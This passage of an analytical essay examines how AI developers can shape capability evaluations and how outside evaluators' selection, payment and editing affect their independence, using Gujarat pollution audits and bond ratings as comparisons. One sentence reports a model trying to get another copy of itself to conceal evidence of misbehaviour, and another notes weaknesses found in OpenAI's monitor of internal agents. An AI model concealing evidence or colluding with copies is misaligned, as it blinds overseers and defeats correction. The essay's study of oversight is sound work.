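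Failing a few easy tasks can raise a model's horizon. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the formula predicts that the model will fail a one-minute task about once in 720 tries. Real models fail such tasks more often, so the best fit has a smaller β. This flattens the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. For example, a model that completes 80% of two-hour tasks has a horizon of 8 hours if β is 1, but about 20 hours if β is 0.6. When METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9.

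Other defensible analyses also give Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon. The middle three rows of this table apply METR's percentages for recent models to the standard figure of 12 hours.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the estimated length of tasks | about 8 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |
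| Use a different curve | as little as 8 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

A regulator with a threshold of ten hours could therefore find the same model above or below it, even if everyone acted in good faith. METR adds that reasonable alternative analyses generally give results within the wide confidence intervals it already publishes, and that the choice of tasks affects the results more than the analysis does. Earlier in March 2026, METR had corrected a mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

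The drop to about seven hours comes almost entirely from a handful of public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, because Opus 4.6 is good at similar tasks elsewhere, and it thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025, when leading models had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar material, "sometimes inadvertently".

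Chance and computer hardware also affect scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at a set of coding tasks. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which attempt was counted. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on another coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. This kind of discretion is fairly easy to remove. For version 4.0, the makers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set time and memory limits generous enough not to affect the score.

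### Publishing the best of 27

A developer that runs a test many times and publishes only the best result can gain an advantage from noise. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

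*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and did not have to publish every score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private variants from academic labs.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. With margins of error of about 20 points, as in this experiment, publishing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points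 to the score on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds about 20.

Singh and colleagues' larger estimates are less well supported. They come from a simulation, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread between the variants' scores. This matters because the gain is proportional to that spread. The best of ten variants scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is about 15 points if the standard deviation is 10, and about 100 points if it is 65.

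LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as users cast new votes. New votes remove the effect of luck because they come after the developer has chosen a variant, but they don't remove real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, though some of that gap may also be luck.

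LMArena sees it as a benefit if private testing helps a developer find its best model. That defence is fair if the developer then releases the model that earned the score, but Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed the public could use the version on the leaderboard. The chosen model might also be better at pleasing Arena voters than at anything else. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on conversations from the site, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena itself.

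Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. For developers that had tested more than ten models at once, LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

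A developer that tests several variants of a model for dangerous abilities would gain by publishing the lowest score. If it then released a different variant, the reassuring score would be for a model that nobody was using.

### What developers leave out of their reports

Readers can allow for such choices only if the developer reports them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to draw up the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, comparison with people, and the interpretation of the results. Under STREAM, a developer can keep dangerous details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them. The checklist grades only the reporting, so a poor test can score well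 if the developer describes it fully.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, though their accounts of single tests usually met far fewer. All three left out an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends including an example question with any hazardous details removed.

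The format of a test can hide a model's progress. OpenAI gave o3 a version of SecureBio's virology test in which each question has one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later used a harder format, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI's choice looks like an ordinary one that happened to hide a difference.

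Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Gemini beat human experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, though the comparison isn't exact because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. The report included Gemini's scores, but without the experts' scores, readers couldn't tell from it that the model was performing at the level of an expert.

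Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with later reports, so the evidence of improvement is indirect. The researchers who applied STREAM had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes an Anthropic system card that covers the elicitation setup, human baselines and thresholds for its biology tests. In September 2026, OpenAI gave both the raw and the refusal-adjusted scores for GPT-6 Astra and explained what was wrong with the tests it was retiring. Outside testers now publish some results themselves. SecureBio published its results for GPT-5.5 and stated that it had access from 2 to 9 April 2026 and that OpenAI had switched off the model's biological content filter.

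Routine reporting looks much worse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. In 180 cases, both the developer and someone else had reported results for the same model on the same test. Outsiders had supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat these tests, such as the maximum length of the model's answers, and developers had supplied none. The figures may understate what developers disclosed, because the database might lack settings that appeared only in a long PDF. They also mostly concern general abilities rather than weapons, so the leading developers' detailed safety reports may well have improved while ordinary test scores still come with almost no explanation.

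### Drawing a conclusion from sixteen answers

A developer also chooses what to infer from its results. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes one example, the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 45%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short.

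Five of the 16 did not choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then gave the reassuring answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this missing answer as a "no". The explanation for the changes may be correct, but some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question too, and following up only the worrying answers corrects mistakes in only one direction.

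The survey's wording also leaned towards reassurance. Anthropic began by telling staff that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a formal risk level, and the table containing the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". This wording is consistent with an employer trying to get a particular answer, but also with a team that simply expected the answer to be no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR was able to find most of these problems because Anthropic had given it the questions and those summaries.

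METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been the only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it released the model. METR also thought the survey addressed too narrow a danger, because AI could speed up research enormously by doing all the engineering and experiments, even if people still chose the direction.

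### Telling deliberate selection from ordinary discretion

To tell whether a tester selected a result deliberately, an outsider needs to know which options the tester had, what result each would have given, and whether the tester had seen those results before choosing. METR's report on Sol provides almost all of this information. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private variants but couldn't see their scores, so their study shows that Meta could have picked the best score, not that it did. The STREAM comparison identifies omissions but not the reasons for them, and the survey's flaws could have arisen with or without deliberate selection.

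According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said in an interview that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different tests to get better results. This is one person's account, but it is the most direct evidence of intent.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for statistical signs that developers select tests that favour their models. It compared models' estimated abilities on nine tests that leading developers had publicly reported and ten that they hadn't. If developers were training for the tests they publicise, or reporting only the flattering ones, their models should do better on the nine. They did, by the equivalent of two or three months of normal progress, but dividing the tests at random often produced a gap of that size. The analysis therefore found no clear evidence of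 selection. With so few tests, it might have missed a modest effect, and because it pooled the developers, it could have missed a single developer that selected heavily.

Comparing developers' scores with outsiders' scores could reveal more about bias. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them (52%) the results differed by more than 5%. This shows how much scores vary, but the direction of the differences would be better evidence of bias. Honest differences in method should favour the developer about as often as they hurt it. If the developer reported the better score in 15 of 20 disagreements, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable only about 2% of the time.

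Developers' results could consistently favor their own models for an innocent reason, because developers know how to get the best performance out of them. But in a test for dangerous abilities, that skill should give the developer a higher, more alarming score than an outsider would get. If developers regularly got lower scores than outsiders on such tests, greater skill could not explain the difference.

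## Who selects, pays and edits outside evaluators

An *outside evaluator* is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety case. Its results are a useful check on the developer's own only if it would publish unfavourable ones. AI developers generally choose their outside evaluators and can often edit what those evaluators publish. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

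### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, set up yearly audits for factories likely to pollute. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered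 the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, went on hiring and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

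- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year they paid for accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

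The repeat visits made it possible to measure auditors' honesty. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit. Many of these readings were only just within it, presumably because that looked less suspicious than a spotless result. Under the new system, false passes were 80% less common, at about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the difference held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself. The same firms therefore reported differently when the factory no longer chose and paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

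About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution the most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so these factories risked the most from an accurate reading.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. Without checks, a better-paid auditor can still take bribes. Checks are weak if the factory still hires the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the work. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

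Assigning auditors to the factories made no clear difference to how many filed an audit. Around 30% in each group filed none.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings are a better guide than Gujarat's old system to how payment affects a respectable firm. The Gujarat system was close to open fraud, and an AI evaluator with a public reputation has far more to lose than someone selling $200 reports. A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay. Until July 1974 the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings, and then it began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

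While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise cut the borrower's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably earned it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in the economy wouldn't produce that pattern, and it would have lifted Moody's ratings too. The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying. But it suggests that a change in who pays can shift expert judgement without anyone faking a measurement. A fifth of a category is a small shift, and it matters most for a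 borrower or an AI model close to a threshold.

### The terms METR works under

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, doesn't fit either pattern neatly. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic did give it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The arrangement therefore lacks the fee that caused the problem in Gujarat, but a developer still decides whether METR gets access and, to varying degrees, what it may publish.

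Three pieces of METR's work in 2026 show the range of terms:

| Work | What the developer could do to the text | What it did, by METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Withhold approval | Nothing that changed conclusions or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; feedback led to minor changes |
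| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the first of these evaluations, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check for confidential information and not change METR's view of the risk. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

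METR also defends these terms. It considers it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and "very reasonable" for them to check a draft for accidental leaks. It would also rather try out methods now than wait for a formal oversight relationship and the friction that would bring. In exchange, OpenAI gave METR a version of the model with the guardrails removed, the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. If OpenAI's lawyers were there to protect its image, they still let METR publish unflattering findings, including a kind of incident in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

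Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under even tighter terms, since Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight.

Anthropic intervened the most, although it was using the weakest of the three powers. In November, it couldn't veto METR's conclusions, but it removed most of the evidence behind them. METR's access probably explains this better than the contract does. METR had spent eleven weeks with unreleased models' scores and internal data, so there was more confidential information to redact than if it had read only one report.

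### The case for redaction

Anthropic told METR that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, what METR could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that this would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. But McCandlish said that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research.

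This argument is stronger here than it would be for most products. A public account of how Anthropic had sped up its research might help its competitors do the same, and so add to the risk METR was assessing. But the company could use the same argument to withhold evidence that embarrassed it, and an outsider who can't see the evidence can't tell whether it is sensitive or just embarrassing.

METR had an important protection in being allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In the theory of disclosure, silence protects a company when nobody knows whether it had anything to hide, and disclosing a redaction removes that doubt. Readers of the November assessment know that important evidence exists, roughly what kind it is, and that they are relying on METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic had held a veto that METR could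 not mention, readers would know none of this and might never learn that a review had taken place.

Not all outside evaluations are heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.

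### Scope and access

A developer can also influence an evaluation before there is any text to edit. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. There is therefore no sign that the company was hiding a bad result, but the public still doesn't know the split. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access overall than it expected.

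Evaluators also need access to the right version of a model. Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a developer changes a model's safeguards after an evaluator's last test, the findings apply to a version the public may never use, even if the evaluator is free to publish them.

METR has little bargaining power because no law entitles it to enter a company. If it rejects the terms on offer, it gets no access and the public gets no report. In the school budget model, a chooser with a bad reversion point accepts almost anything, so the terms reflect what developers are willing to give. METR still has reason to accept them, since a minority of the key evidence is better than none, and it published enough in November to contradict Anthropic's wording about Anthropic's own threshold.

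An evaluator may also worry about losing future access to companies, and METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could have this effect. A cruder form of the same worry kept auditors lenient in Gujarat. The record so far is mildly encouraging. In May 2026 METR published a review that found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. When Anthropic prepared a revised report, METR published its original review alongside the updated one and told readers to start with the original. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This evidence comes from one company and one evaluator, at a time when the company was publicly committed to outside scrutiny.

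### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Since autumn 2026 some evaluators have worked inside the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it is letting outsiders see the information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. It aims to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own.

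EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can no longer veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessors.

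This partly solves the access problem. Evaluators who can look things up don't have to know in advance which document to ask for, and it would be harder for a company to show them a tidied-up version of events. It doesn't change who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its permission does depend on it operationally, at least in the everyday sense. Any arrangement with this much access would have the same drawback.

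Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, however hard they try. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since better incentives changed what auditors reported, but those auditors spent three days a year at each factory. Six people who share a canteen with Anthropic's researchers may come to see the risks as the researchers do, or may just like the researchers. Gujarat's limit of three years in a row would be easy to copy.

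METR disclosed that one member of its team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, and that the person received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without the conflict reviewed the person's work. Few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and the developers can pay more than anyone else, so similar conflicts will arise again.

### What companies do with the findings

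Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines whether outside evaluations have a similar effect in AI. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that indicated a possible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

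The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company took a definite step (such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access), documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding.

This definition is demanding, and a company could behave well without meeting it. It might have fixed the fault without announcing it, which is often sensible when the finding is a way around a safeguard. It might have announced the fix without saying who prompted it, or its own staff might have found the fault first. It might also have retired the model or had good reason to think the evaluator was mistaken. The published record is consistent with any response rate from 14% to 100%. If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154, for example, they responded to 57% of the findings instead of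 14%.

The count could also make companies look better than they are. It includes only public findings, so it would miss any that a developer blocked. Companies' public responses may also be unverified. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

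The 86% figure does show that outsiders usually can't find out whether an evaluation changed anything. Policymakers took up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented form, and only one of these cases involved binding action. The Belfer researchers contrast this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. An AI law could require a written reply to each significant finding within, say, 60 days, with a confidential version for the regulator where publication would be dangerous. This would cost little and would work no matter who had selected the evaluator.

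### An independence standard and its gaps

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a 19-page standard with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. It sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including that the developer exercised no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators are also asked to disclose conflicts of interest.

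In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for conflicts of interest that AEF-1 would miss. The employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. Someone who left last month or has a job offer would pass. METR's assessment of Anthropic recorded a "No" on this question, despite the job talks. Scientific journals handle this by setting a look-back period. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission.

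The rule on control applies to the developer under evaluation, not its rivals. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement. Any bias from the stake might make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with ties to a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

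Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with the hope of future access, and that it doesn't make evaluators' donors disclose their stakes in AI companies. The second objection builds on an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which maps the ties between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

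None of this shows that an evaluator softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman says the point is about structure and public trust more than individual conduct. The comparison with oil also omits that many of these donors gave because they think AI may be catastrophically dangerous, so their funding could push an evaluator towards alarm as easily as towards reassurance. The test in METR's own policy is whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. That is a better test than AEF-1's checklist, and METR met the spirit of it by disclosing the job talks.

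Most of the gaps would be easy to close. Journals generally ask authors to declare recent ties but don't exclude them for having them, so the Forum could adopt a similar 48-month disclosure rule without losing any evaluators. But even with a perfect disclosure rule, readers would learn only about the evaluator's interests, and the developer would still choose whom to invite.

### Licensed verifiers

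The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Licensing would keep out incompetent verifiers and give the rest something to lose. Verifiers would also have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk directly to the Commerce Secretary, so developers couldn't redact the warning.

But the developer would still select and pay the verifier, and Gujarat's auditors held certificates too. Selection can do harm even if every verifier is honest. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and a model is so borderline that each independently has an even chance of passing it. A verifier assigned at random would pass the model half the time. A developer that can sound out all five before hiring one has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one that would pass it. In practice the five would share many opinions, so the advantage would be smaller,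 but it would disappear only if they agreed completely. The department could remove most of this advantage by assigning verifiers itself, without changing the rest of the scheme.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require developers to insure against the harm their models do. The insurer would want an accurate evaluation because its own money would be at stake. It could choose the evaluator and see the full results, so the developer would lose control over selection and editing. The developer's premiums would ultimately pay for the evaluation, but it couldn't withhold the fee from an evaluator it disliked.

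An insurer loses only what its policy covers. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, the policy covers $1 billion, and a $2 million evaluation would lower the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand. The evaluation would save society $100 million on average but the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer won't pay for it. Insurers would therefore be better suited to handling moderate harms that happen often enough to price. For the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mostly about, they would have no record of claims and too little at stake. If the developer can pick its insurer, an insurer known for lenient evaluations and low premiums may also win the business, much as S&P's ratings rose for its most valuable customers.

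### A common fund with assigned evaluators

Copying Gujarat most closely would mean a compulsory levy on developers, paid into a fund that an independent body uses to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. Developers would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. Evaluators would also depend less on donors, which would address Bak-Coleman's complaint about charities. Money shouldn't be an obstacle. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

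Qualified evaluators are harder to find. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained to take the same measurements. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and they aren't interchangeable. A group that tests whether models can help with biological weapons can't simply take over an assessment of AI research. Some jobs may have only one or two qualified candidates. Even a choice between two would help, because the developer could no longer be sure of getting the one it preferred.

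Re-checking is harder still in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same pipe a week or two later and compare the numbers. If each audit had a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who falsified ten would have had an 89% chance of having at least one revisited. But two honest AI evaluators can get quite different results from the same model, so a mismatch proves little, and a bonus for accuracy might end up rewarding evaluators for agreeing with the other team.

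In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra also argues that standards can't develop while everyone relies on opaque judgement, so heavy redaction is more harmful than it looks because it slows the science that would make real audits possible. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, makes a related point in the EconoTimes article, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

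A fund wouldn't settle who edits the reports either, because Anthropic could redact an assigned evaluator's report as heavily as it redacted METR's. The closest equivalent to a repeat visit would be to give the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator, or to a regulator bound by secrecy, and let it say publicly whether it reaches the same conclusion. Competitors would learn nothing from that, and readers would have a second opinion to rely on.

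### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of assurance levels, from audits of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would help readers distinguish between reviews that may now both be called "independent", such as a light reading of a company's own report and eleven weeks of work with its internal data.

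The levels measure how deeply an auditor looks, not who chose the auditor. A company could buy a thorough audit from a firm it had picked for being sympathetic. Deeper audits make some kinds of favouritism harder, because an auditor with full access has less excuse for missing a problem. But they also involve longer contact with the company and give it more confidential material to redact. The public would therefore learn more from a grade if the auditor had to print beside it who selected the auditor, who paid, and who could change the text.

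## Tests written by someone other than the developer

An evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid may still run the developer's test. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outsiders who confirm a company's evaluation, by repeating it or checking its reasoning, from outsiders who apply their own methods. Confirming an evaluation can catch a wrong score or a weak inference, but will probably miss a danger the test wasn't designed to detect. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey combined both approaches.

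### Four possible authors

Thurnherr and colleagues think the best author of a test depends on what the test measures. It could be a developer, a government institute, an institute working with hired experts or a third party working on a grant. A government should first ask which of these are capable of writing the test, then which of the capable ones would be fastest, which are independent enough, and whether a public body would notice if the finished test didn't work.

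Thurnherr and colleagues would have a government institute test whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the tester may need classified information and deep access to the model. Measuring how much a model helps people with unclassified laboratory work requires biological expertise more than access, so they would fund several outside groups to do it, and perhaps also require developers to write tests that others can check. They would also pay outsiders to test for cyber misuse with only the access an ordinary customer has.

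Grants for outside tests can come from governments, foundations or AI companies, so a developer may still fund a test that someone else wrote.

### Outcomes agreed by patients and researchers

Medicine has tried outside authorship on a large scale. A *core outcome set* is a minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a particular disease should measure and report. Researchers, doctors and, in most newer sets, patients agree on the list. A sponsor that follows it can add other outcomes but can't leave out listed ones that might make its treatment look bad.

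Many trials don't use the lists. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked for studies of how often trials used any of 337 sets, and found such studies for only 17 sets. The share of trials measuring a complete set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. Eight of the 11 sets with such a figure had at least one study that put it at 20% or less. Some of these studies included trials that began before the set existed, so the lowest figures are a little unfair.

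The FDA endorsed the arthritis set in 1996 and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), did so in 1998. Use of the set rose afterwards. Hughes, Kirkham and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation*, contrast this with other sets, most of which were measured in full in fewer than 7% of trials. None of the studies of those sets reported a regulator's endorsement. Arthritis researchers also had an organised group promoting common outcomes, so endorsement may not be the only reason use rose.

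A funder's recommendation achieved less. In 2012 a British public research programme began telling applicants to use a core outcome set if one existed. Over the next four years, a published set was available for 24 applications, and seven used it.

Long lists of outcomes probably put researchers off. Shorey, Williamson and Dodd (2025), in *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake*, found that 12 of 19 trials for a painful skin disease planned to measure all six outcomes in its core outcome set. For bronchiectasis, a lung disease with an 18-outcome set, none of 24 trials planned to measure every outcome, and only one planned to measure all five priority outcomes. Researchers also like to choose outcomes themselves. *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials* (2022) surveyed 31 of them, and their own preferences were the most common barrier to using a set, at 68%.

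Regulators don't always ask for the agreed outcomes either. *Comparison of published core outcome sets with outcomes recommended in regulatory guidance* (Saldanha, Dodd and colleagues, 2022) matched 38 sets with official guidance on the same diseases. In the median comparison, 70% of a set's outcomes appeared in some form in the EMA's guidance and 52% in the FDA's. A company could therefore follow the FDA's advice and skip about half of what patients and researchers had asked for. An AI regulator that wants developers to run an outside test will probably have to require it by name.

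### The European car test

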